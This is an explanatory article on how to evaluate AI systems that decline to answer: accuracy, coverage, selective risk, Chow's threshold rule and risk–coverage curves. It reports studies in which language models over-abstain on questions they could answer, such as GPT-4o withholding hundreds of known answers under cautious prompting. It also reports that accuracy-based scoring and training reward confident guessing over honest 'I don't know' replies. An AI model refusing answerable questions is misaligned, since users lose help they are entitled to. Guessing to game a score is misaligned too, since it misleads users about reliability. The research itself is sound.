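# Defining What a Model Should Know Before Scoring Its Decisions to Abstain

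## Why can the same record of answers and abstentions be good for one model and bad for another?

A question-answering system abstains when it chooses to give no answer. An image classifier in a hospital can pass a doubtful scan to a radiologist, and a language model (a program trained on text to generate more text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) can reply "I don't know". Developers want systems to have this option because a wrong answer often does more harm than a missing one. Judging whether a system abstains well is harder than checking its answers, because the evaluator needs a reference as well as the correct answers. A reference is a standard that settles, for each question, whether the system should have been able to answer it.

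Models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A model may have learned every step of making a nerve agent and still refuse to describe them because its developer trained it to refuse. This is a policy refusal, made on grounds of safety or conduct regardless of what the model knows. Abstention in the strict sense means declining because the model does not know the answer or because nobody could determine it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the term more broadly, for any refusal to answer because of a defect in the query, a gap in the model's knowledge, or human values, so its definition includes safety refusals. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how training examples change a model's behaviour, tests safety refusals and "I don't know" responses with separate sets of questions because their causes differ: "epistemic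 uncertainty versus policy violation". The distinction is less clear inside a model, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activation patterns behind the various kinds of declining partly overlap. An evaluation still has to exclude policy refusals before counting abstentions, because otherwise a model that knows an answer and rightly withholds it looks either ignorant or too cautious.

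### Two identical records

Once policy refusals are excluded, each question ends in a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. The basic measures are ratios of the counts of these outcomes.

- Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- Coverage = (correct + wrong answers) ÷ all questions
- Selective risk = wrong answers ÷ (correct + wrong answers)

Any single score has to assign a value to abstentions. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy counts an abstention like a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions) counts it like a correct one. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy gives an abstention a value halfway between the two. In their hypothetical example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another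 answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has a lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second has higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). They recommend reporting coverage and selective risk together and comparing systems at equal coverage.

Comparing models at equal coverage can still miss a difference between them. For example, two hypothetical models, A and B, are given the same 100 questions, and each gets 50 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. An evaluator then requires each model to answer the 30 questions it abstained on.

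| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 50 / 20 / 30 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 71% | 71% |
| Selective risk | 29% | 29% |
| Forced answers to the 30: right / wrong | 25 / 5 | 3 / 27 |
| Score with abstentions | 30 | 30 |
| Score when forced to answer everything | 50 | 6 |

A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. With abstentions, both models have 50 − 20 = 30 points. If forced to answer, A would gain 25 points and lose 5, while B would gain 3 and lose 27. Abstaining lowered A's score by 20 points and raised B's by 24. In general, if a system withholds *m* answers of which *k* would have been right, abstaining changes its score by *m* − 2*k* points. The change is zero when exactly half would have been right, and a heavier penalty for errors raises this break-even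 fraction.

A still knows more than B, since it would get 75 of the 100 questions right if it answered them all, and B would get only 53. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) recommends this comparison to anyone who may one day need the hidden answers, for instance as a backup when the human expert is unavailable. B is better at choosing what to withhold. It leads by 77 to 55 on a measure from *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015), which credits correct answers given and wrong answers withheld. Neither difference between the models appears in the three published counts.

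### The missing split

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) assumes an oracle that determines, for each question, whether the model knows the answer. Combining that with whether the model answers or abstains gives four cells. The figures below use the forced answers instead of the oracle.

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows | Correct answer (A 50, B 50) | Over-abstention (A 25, B 3) |
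| Model does not know | Wrong answer (A 20, B 20) | Warranted abstention (A 5, B 27) |

A published record fills in the left-hand column but gives only the total of the right-hand one, so the model may have known the answers to none, some or all of the 30 questions it abstained on. From the counts alone, either model's accuracy without abstentions could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, and abstaining could have raised or lowered its score by as much as 30 points.

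Real results also don't show how many abstentions were on questions the model could have answered. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reproduces nearly identical results for two 2024 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Claude 3 Sonnet got 5.7% correct and 19.3% wrong and did not attempt 75.0%, while the figures for Claude 3 Haiku were 5.1%, 19.6% and 75.3%. Altinisik and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B, they report 63.5% correct, 21.4% wrong and 15.2% abstentions, without dividing the abstentions further. They can divide them only after retraining the model, when they count an abstention as unnecessary if the original version had answered that question correctly. For one retrained version, this gives 10.1% unnecessary and 24.2% appropriate abstentions. Under this method, abstaining on a question that the original version also declined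 never counts as unnecessary, even if the model knew the answer.

Choe and colleagues treat abstentions as missing data and show when an evaluator can estimate how a system would have done on the inputs it declined. The evaluator can estimate this from the inputs the system did answer, provided the system has at least a small chance of answering every input. If the system always declines certain inputs, the estimate is impossible without further assumptions, because the record would be the same however bad its answers to those inputs would have been.

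An evaluator who can query the model directly can more simply remove the option to abstain and ask again. Zhang and colleagues in effect do this when they compute the share of withheld questions that a model had first answered wrongly. In the invented example, that share is 17% for A and 90% for B. Across nine combinations of model and question set, they found that the average share ranged from 59%, when a crude probability score decided what to withhold, to 85% with a better score. The averages for these real systems fall between the figures for A and B, and with the crude score about four in ten withheld answers were right.

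In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same 1,000 four-option questions with and without a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o got 637 right when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, and abstained on 566. It therefore abstained on at least 203 questions that it had got right when forced to choose, since at most 434 of those 637 could be among the questions it still answered. If its accuracy on those 434 was the same in both runs, the number is 337, or 60% of the questions it abstained on. This was partly due to the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option (all of them had one) and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

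A model's abstention rate may reflect its prompting, or a general readiness to decline, more than the question it is asked. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and found abstention rates from 0.0% to 63.0% when the right answer was among the options. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised the rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. A model may not know the right answer even when it is among the options, but the rates varied much more between models than they rose when the right answer was removed. This is a reason not to treat an abstention rate as a measure of ignorance.

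### Lucky guesses

Forced answers are also an imperfect reference, because a model can be right without knowing the answer. Some of GPT-4o's 203 withheld successes may be lucky guesses, since blind guessing among four options would get about 142 of 566 questions right. The four-cell table has no cell for correct guesses, because Altinisik and colleagues equate a correct answer with a known one. The corresponding table in Wen and colleagues allows only wrong answers and abstentions on questions where the model should abstain, which excludes correct answers by definition.

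The size of the error depends on how easy it is to guess. Suppose A's 30 withheld questions had been true-or-false, and that A either knew an answer or tossed a coin. Getting 25 right would then mean knowing 20 and guessing half of the other 10 correctly, so A would have 20 over-abstentions and five lucky guesses. The same correction applies to a 2025 experiment by Ling, Liu and colleagues. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* reports that three lightweight models were asked whether conclusions were true or false given a set of statements. When "Unknown" was added as a possible reply, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. An irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown" had much the same effect. When the researchers repeated the withheld questions without the extra option, the models got about 66% right.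 This is clearly above the 50% expected by chance, which is good evidence that the models had withheld answers they could have given. Under the coin-toss assumption, however, they knew only about 32% of those answers, roughly half the raw figure.

Luck can also inflate the left-hand column. Some of the 50 correct answers that A and B gave when allowed to abstain may have been guesses, and by a strict standard the models should have abstained on those questions.

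### Able to answer, entitled to answer

Saying that a system "should have answered" can mean that it was able to answer or that it was entitled to, and a lucky guess meets only the first condition. A system is able to answer if it would produce the correct answer when made to answer. It is entitled to answer if its evidence and training give it sufficient grounds, considering what is at stake.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether models abstain when neither their training nor the documents they are given entitle them to answer. The questions are about the video game Minecraft, and the documents are passages from a copy of the game's wiki that ends on 31 March 2025. For 300 of the 1,000 questions, the answer appears only on wiki pages created after that date. One such question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older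 pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. One model responded that the context did not contain the answer, which counts as a correct abstention. Another answered 8, which counts as a failure. A third answered that the item did not exist and would therefore provide 0 points, which also counts as a failure because the model had no basis for denying the item's existence. The benchmark also keeps questions that a model could answer only by assuming that an old rule carries over to a new item, such as whether copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools accept. Such a guess "may be right", the researchers write, but the model should abstain because neither the documents nor its training establishes the answer.

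Ability and entitlement need different kinds of reference. Finding out what a system is able to answer requires testing that system, and the result applies only to it and may change when its developer retrains it. Entitlement depends on the information the system had, so an evaluator can often determine it by inspecting documents and dates, and reach the same verdict for every model with the same sources. The verdicts on ability and entitlement can conflict. Suppose that the 30 questions on which A abstained all concerned facts later than its training data and missing from its documents. Measured by ability, A over-abstained 25 times, but under *DeclineCraft*'s definition of entitlement, all 30 abstentions were warranted and A was not entitled to the 20 points it gave up.

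Twenty-five correct answers out of thirty is a lot to attribute to luck, which seems to weaken the case for the strict rule. If new items in a game nearly always behave like old ones, a model that extrapolates will nearly always be right, and that regularity is a kind of evidence. Someone who considers a reliable method sufficient grounds for answering would let the model answer, perhaps with a warning. The strict rule has the advantage that an evaluator can check it against a text.

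A model can also be entitled to answer but unable to, as when it is given a passage that contains the answer, fails to use it and abstains. The evaluator still has to decide whether entitlement depends on what the collection contains or on what the model was shown. In the test by Thakur and colleagues, the wiki copy contained the answers to all 700 answerable questions, but the search tool gave the model the passage chosen as the question's source in only 91.0% of cases. A model that abstained in one of the other cases may not have been shown the answer.

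The stakes of a question affect only whether a model is entitled to answer, not whether it is able to. Kumaran and colleagues note that a doubtful answer to a high-stakes question, in medicine for example, usually does more harm than a refusal. A model with a 70% chance of being right about a drug dose and about the capital of a province is equally able to answer both questions, but it may be entitled to name the capital in a pub quiz and not the dose on a hospital ward.

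## When should a system decline to answer if its chance of being right is known?

A machine that reads printed characters can reject a smudged one and leave it to a clerk. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow derived a rule for when it should do so, assuming that the designer knows the machine's chance of being right about each character. The machine should reject a character when that chance is lower than the stakes require, and Chow showed how to calculate the required chance.

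Suppose that a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores 0. If the system's best answer has a chance *p* of being right, answering scores on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is worth more when this average is above zero, which means when

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, *t*. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. A system with a 0.6 chance of being right would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. With a 0.8 chance, it would score 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2 on average, so it should answer.

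| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score for answering at *p* = 0.6 | Average score for answering at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Chow counted losses instead of points. A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one a loss of 1, and a rejection a fixed loss *c*. The average loss from answering is 1 − *p*, so the system should answer only if 1 − *p* is less than *c*, that is, if *p* > 1 − *c*. This rule gives the same decisions as the points version when *c* = 1 ÷ (1 + *L*), so a penalty of 3 corresponds to a rejection loss of 0.25. At a chance of 0.6, the average loss from answering is 0.4 and the system should reject, while at 0.8 it is 0.2 and the system should answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes another version, proposed for language models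 by the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*. The versions use different scores but lead to the same decisions.

The rule does not require an exact probability. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that if the threshold is 0.8, a system should answer whether its chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96. They therefore train classifiers to learn only whether the probability for an input is above or below a threshold. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, one classifier would test whether the chance of disease is above 80%, and another whether it is above 20%. The system answers yes if both tests are positive, answers no if both are negative, and abstains if only the 20% test is positive.

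The number of possible answers also affects when a system should abstain. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the system should never abstain if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1. With four options, the most likely answer has at least a 25% chance, so abstaining can be the better choice only if the penalty exceeds one third.

### Three ways to set the cut-off

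Chow's rule requires a penalty for abstaining, which often nobody can specify. The losses from an error and an abstention may be in different units, such as a patient's health and a radiologist's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three formulations of the problem, two of which don't require this penalty.

- The cost-based model is Chow's. It minimises the average loss, counting a fixed cost for each rejection.
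- The bounded-improvement model maximises coverage, provided that selective risk does not exceed a target.
- The bounded-coverage model minimises selective risk, provided that coverage does not fall below a target.

For example, suppose a system faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 easy ones, 80% on each of 30 medium ones and 60% on each of 30 hard ones. The three formulations give these results, on average:

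| Formulation | Requirement | Questions answered | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | Rejection costs 0.25 | 40 easy, 30 medium | 70% | 11.4% |
| Bounded-improvement | Selective risk at most 10% | 40 easy, 20 medium | 60% | 10% |
| Bounded-coverage | Coverage at least 80% | 40 easy, 30 medium, 10 hard | 80% | 15% |

Franc and his co-authors proved that if the true probabilities are known, the same kind of strategy is optimal in all three cases. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, accepts every input whose risk is below a cut-off and rejects those above it. It may have to choose at random among inputs exactly at the cut-off, as it does when it answers 20 of the 30 medium questions in the second row. Apart from the cut-off, it needs only the order of the inputs by risk, so a confidence score that ranks them correctly is enough.

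The formulations still differ on individual questions. In the cost-based model, whether a system should answer a question depends only on its chance of being right about that question. In the bounded-improvement model, it also depends on the other questions. The system in the example can answer medium questions, each with a 20% risk of error, because the easy ones bring the average down to 10%. If there were 20 easy questions instead of 40, it could answer only 10 medium ones and would have to decline more of them, even though its chance of being right on each was unchanged. An evaluator who uses a target for selective risk as the reference can therefore judge a set of decisions, but can't say from one question alone that the system should have answered it.

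### What one outcome cannot show

Under Chow's rule, the reference is a probability, which an answer key doesn't contain. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, the penalty is 3, and the system abstains every time. All 100 abstentions are correct under the rule. If an evaluator then forces the system to answer, about 60 of the answers will be right. An evaluator who treats every correct forced answer as known would count about 60 over-abstentions when there were none. It would also be a mistake to count every error as a failure to abstain. A system that answers 100 questions with an 80% chance of being right on each will make about 20 errors, but under the same penalty it was right to answer all of them.

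One outcome therefore can't show whether an abstention was correct, but a group of outcomes can give some evidence. The earlier formula, *m* − 2*k*, gives the effect of withholding *m* answers, *k* of which would have been right, when the penalty is 1. With a penalty of *L*, the effect is *Lm* − (1 + *L*)*k*, and abstaining breaks even when the share of withheld answers that would have been right is *t*. Model A in the earlier example would have got 83% of its 30 withheld answers right. Abstaining lowered its score by 10 points with a penalty of 3, but would raise it by 20 with a penalty of 9.

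Even this conclusion applies only to the group as a whole. A's 30 questions might consist of 20 that it was certain to get right and 10 on which it had an even chance. At either penalty, it should then have answered the 20 and declined the 10, rather than declining all 30. Small groups can also give misleading estimates. A system with a 60% chance of being right on each of ten independent questions will get eight or more right about one time in six, which would suggest a chance above 75%.

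### When the probability is only an estimate

Chow's derivation assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls this "impossible in practice", so designers use estimates instead, such as the probabilities that a neural network outputs. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (Sousa and Cardoso, 2018) reports that Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when these estimates contain significant errors.

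An error in a system's estimate of its chance of being right lowers its expected score only if the estimate and the true chance *p* fall on opposite sides of the threshold *t*. By the same algebra as the rule, the system then loses (1 + *L*) × |*p* − *t*| points on average. Suppose the penalty *L* is 3, so the threshold is 0.75, and a system estimates its chance at 0.8 when it is really 0.65. It answers, expecting to gain 0.2 points, but loses 0.4 on average. If the true chance were 0.74, it would lose only 0.04. If it estimated 0.95 and the true chance were 0.8, the error would make no difference, because it should answer in either case.

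Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for separate classes. Suppose a scanner overstates its chance of being right by 10 points when it labels a growth harmless and understates it by 10 points when it labels one dangerous. If it should give a label only when the true chance is above 0.75, it should give the harmless label when it reports more than 0.85 and the dangerous label when it reports more than 0.65. A single cut-off of 0.75 on the reported chance would let through too many harmless labels and hold back too many dangerous ones. *Abstaining Classification* avoids both probabilities and costs. Its method sets limits on the rejection rates and searches for two cut-offs that satisfy them.

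*Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) separately analyses two ways that poor probability estimates can do damage. If the designer fixes the abstention rate, the system may decline the wrong inputs, making the answers it gives less accurate. If the designer fixes the accuracy instead, the system has to abstain more often than it would with the true probabilities. More data for setting the cut-off can't remove the loss from poor estimates, which remains even though the analysis assumes an unlimited supply of such data.

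### Whose probability is it?

The same smudged shape given to Chow's machine may be a zero in one document and the letter O in another. A 0.8 chance that it is a zero means that 80% of the shapes that look like it are zeros. But a question such as "In what year did this painter die?" has the same answer every time someone asks it. Once the system has settled on a reply, its chance of being right is therefore either 1 or 0.

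Taken literally, the rule would then require a system to answer exactly when it is right. Moon calculated how this perfect selection would score for 12 versions of small open models on 500 short factual questions, and compared it with a realistic policy. The realistic policy asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used known answers to convert the response into a probability, and applied the threshold to that probability. On the scale where an abstention earns *t*, perfect selection at a threshold of 0.5 scored 0.237 above always abstaining, and the realistic policy scored 0.092 above it. At a threshold of 0.75, the gains were 0.119 and 0.012. The realistic policy therefore obtained 39% of the gain from perfect selection at 0.5 and 10% at 0.75. But no system could select perfectly without already knowing which of its answers were wrong.

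A probability between 0 and 1 has to come from somewhere else, and one candidate is the share of similar questions the model answers correctly. The evaluator must then decide which questions count as similar. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions about years of death right, but only 40% of questions about minor painters. Both percentages can be accurate. If the penalty is 3 and the question asks when a minor painter died, the model should answer if the evaluator groups the question with others about years of death, and abstain if the evaluator groups it with others about minor painters. A narrower group fits the question better but contains fewer examples from which to measure the rate, and the narrowest group is the question itself, where the rate is 0 or 1 again.

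Moon's results show that the choice of group can have a large effect. In one test, the conversion to probabilities used answers from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, while the test questions came from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions and did worse than if they had always abstained. The estimates were accurate for TriviaQA but too high for PopQA. When the two sets were swapped, the same procedure made the models cautious.

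The chance of being right can also mean the share of correct replies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an evaluator can ask a question ten times and count how many replies are right. This gives a rate for one model and one question, without having to decide which questions are similar. However, the rate depends on the model's settings. If the model always takes the most likely next word, it gives the same reply each time and the rate is 0 or 1. The system can't compute the rate because it doesn't have the answer key. It can observe only how often its replies agree, and a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer all ten times. To turn agreement into a chance of being right, someone has to check how often replies with that much agreement are correct, which again means finding similar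 questions.

The probability could also be the model's own belief, which an evaluator might learn by asking the model. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and told them the penalty for errors. They then measured how far each model's decisions departed from the rule, taking its stated confidence as the true probability. At penalties of 10 and above, Qwen3-Next-Think had the smallest departure (0.025) and GPT-5-nano the largest (0.368). But when Wang and colleagues scored the answers on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano did better (−0.688, against −0.790 for Qwen3-Next-Think). Qwen3-Next-Think's decision to answer nearly everything was fairly consistent with the average confidence it reported, 94%, but that confidence was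 far too high.

A model's own belief is the right reference for judging whether it acts on that belief. For a user who bears the consequences of errors, the model's accuracy rate on similar questions is more useful, because it is the only one of these quantities that predicts how many errors the model will make.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Scoring by accuracy amounts to Chow's rule with a penalty of zero. The threshold is then also zero, so a system should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. It doesn't matter whose probability the evaluator means or how well the system can estimate it, because a guess can gain a point but can't lose one.

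*The Missing "I Don't Know"* compares guessing with abstaining on four widely used tests. On MMLU and HellaSwag, where each question has four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 points on average and an abstention scores 0. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, which contains programming tasks, a blind guess scores almost nothing, but never less than an abstention.

Scoring by accuracy alone can rank a model that guesses above a more knowledgeable one that abstains. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and abstains on the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and guesses at random on the other 50. The first has an accuracy of 60%, while the second has an expected accuracy of 62.5%, with 37.5 wrong answers. Deducting one point for each wrong answer puts the first model ahead, with 60 points to an expected 25.

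OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty would not change developers' incentives, and that the main scoreboards have to stop rewarding lucky guesses. Training often rewards lucky guesses too. In a standard method of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, *Honesty over Accuracy*, 2025), so the model gains nothing by declining to answer.

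Some tests record abstentions separately. SimpleQA grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. That description doesn't specify how confident the model should be, so a model that answers when its chance of being right is at least 0.6 and one that requires at least 0.9 could both fit it.

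### Telling models the rule

Kalai and colleagues propose settling this by stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. In an experiment published in *Nature* in April 2026, they tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The questions are hard by design. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most had to induce a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to be included, and each has a single indisputable answer that doesn't change over time.

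The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, describes how the experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four of the strongest models available around the start of 2026. Each model answered the questions under stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and also when shown only the question, without the rule. GPT-4.1 graded the replies.

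When the rule is hidden, a model can't adjust to the penalty, so the researchers needed only one set of answers, which they scored four times. The score is the percentage correct minus *L* times the percentage wrong, so it falls in a straight line as the penalty *L* rises. Claude 3 Sonnet, which got 5.7% correct and 19.3% wrong in the figures given earlier, would score 5.7 with no penalty, −13.6 with a penalty of 1, −52.2 with a penalty of 3 and −168 with a penalty of 9.

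Stating the rule had too small an effect. Moon reports that all four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. The negative scores mean that, of the questions each model chose to answer, it got fewer than 75% right when the prompt set a threshold of 75%, and fewer than 90% right when the threshold was 90%.

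The researchers also tried a consistency check as a mitigation. They sampled two answers to each question and replaced them with "I don't know" if they disagreed. In an invented example, each sample is right 60% of the time, the two samples are independent, and two wrong answers match a quarter of the time. Both samples are then right in 36% of cases and agree on a wrong answer in 4%, so the system answers 40% of the questions and gets 90% of those right. Its average score rises from −0.6 to +0.24 with a penalty of 3, and from −3.0 to zero with a penalty of 9. Real samples from one model are not independent, and the check can't catch an error that the model makes every time. It also applies the same standard of caution whatever the penalty.

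Other researchers found even less response to stated stakes. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 frontier models from 2025 on school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions, telling them that each error would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw little change in abstention as penalties rose from 0.1 to 100, even when they told the models to use their confidence in deciding. The models in the *Nature* experiment were mostly newer and were given the threshold directly instead of having to derive it from a penalty, which may explain part of the difference.

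A model might fail to follow the rule because it lacks an accurate estimate of its chance of being right, or because it doesn't apply the threshold to the estimate it has. Moon tested the second possibility by supplying the chance. On 50 questions, each model was given its own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, such as 70%, and the scoring rule. It then had to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 small models averaged 0.037. A model that responded only gradually, but around the right thresholds, could still have scored 0.22. Some models were also influenced by their own assessments of the answer, so the test does not perfectly isolate the use of the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own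 answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

The wording of the prompt affected the 12 small models much more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point. Someone who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were obeying a strict threshold. Moon's better test is whether decisions change in the right direction as the threshold rises. A model whose beliefs stay the same should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, one model did this or something equally inconsistent on 40% of the questions. These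 results may not hold for the strongest models.

If models don't apply the threshold themselves, a developer can apply it for them. Wang and colleagues let each model answer only when its stated confidence exceeded *t*. At penalties of 10 and above on Humanity's Last Exam, the scores of all ten models improved. GPT-5-nano rose from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. All ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because their stated confidence was higher than their real chance of being right.

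Training has a stronger effect than instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*L* for an error. With no penalty, it gave wrong answers about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and it abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. Each version scored well only under some penalties. The version trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points when scored without one, but −2.36 when scored with a penalty of 20. The version trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 when scored with a penalty of 20. When the researchers trained a single model to read the penalty from the prompt, its behavior changed in the right direction, but only weakly.

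Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would do good. The developer then has to choose a threshold for everyone, or the model has to infer the stakes from the question. An evaluator also has to set a threshold before judging the result, since a model with an 80% chance of being right should answer if the penalty for an error is three times the reward for a correct answer, but abstain if it is nine times the reward.

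## What do risk–coverage curves measure, and what do they leave out?

A risk–coverage curve plots a system's selective risk at each level of coverage, from answering only the question it is most confident about to answering all of them. The curve covers every possible threshold, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose one. Researchers use these curves, or a single number computed from them, to compare systems without first deciding how heavily to penalize errors.

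The curve describes a selective classifier, which is a predictor together with a rule for when to use it. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines it as a pair (*f*, *g*). The classifier *f* has an answer for every input, and the selection function *g* gives the probability, often just 0 or 1, that the system outputs that answer. When the system declines an input, it outputs "I don't know" (the wording of *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*), although *f* still has an answer for it.

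The selection rule that El-Yaniv and Wiener studied most closely answers only when every candidate classifier that fits the training examples gives the same answer, so it uses no confidence scores. Suppose a clinic knows that patients have an infection exactly when their temperature is above some cut-off, but doesn't know the cut-off. In its records, everyone at 37.5°C or below was healthy and everyone at 38.5°C or above was infected. Any cut-off between those temperatures fits the records, so the rule abstains inside that range and answers outside it. If one of the candidates is correct, the rule never makes an error. This is close to the idea of entitlement, since the rule abstains where the evidence doesn't determine the answer. With a finite list of candidates, it declines a smaller share of inputs as examples accumulate. But for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight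 line or its equivalent in more dimensions, there are distributions of inputs under which any learner that guarantees zero errors must decline everything.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the framework to neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They gave each of a trained classifier's answers a confidence score. The system answered only when the score passed a cut-off, and varying that cut-off produces the risk–coverage curve.

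### A curve from ten questions

Suppose a model, C, answers ten questions, and an evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident. Lowering the confidence cut-off past one answer at a time gives ten points on the risk–coverage curve.

| Questions answered | Confidence in the last one added | That answer is | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 |
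| 2 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | wrong | 30% | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.90 | right | 40% | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.84 | right | 50% | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.80 | wrong | 60% | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.71 | right | 70% | 2 ÷ 7 = 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.65 | wrong | 80% | 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.52 | right | 90% | 3 ÷ 9 = 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.400 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, here 2.511 ÷ 10 = 0.251. A lower AURC is better. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) proposed it as a measure of how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score were random, selective risk would be about the same at every coverage, and the AURC would on average equal the error rate, 0.4.

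Their example is a network that sorts small photographs into the 100 categories of the CIFAR-100 dataset. Its confidence score is the highest probability it assigns to any category. On 10,000 test images, it was wrong about 29% of the time when it answered everything and about 6% when it answered only the half it was most confident about.

Published AURC figures are not all comparable, because researchers compute the area in different ways. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests abstention in scientific reasoning, joins the points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them. For model C that gives 0.231 instead of 0.251, although the difference disappears with thousands of questions. When scores are tied, the result also depends on the order of the tied answers. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of image classifiers, averages over all possible orders within a tie. The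 handling of ties matters for language models that state their confidence in round numbers. With this averaging, a model that gives "90%" for every answer has an AURC equal to its error rate.

### The best possible order

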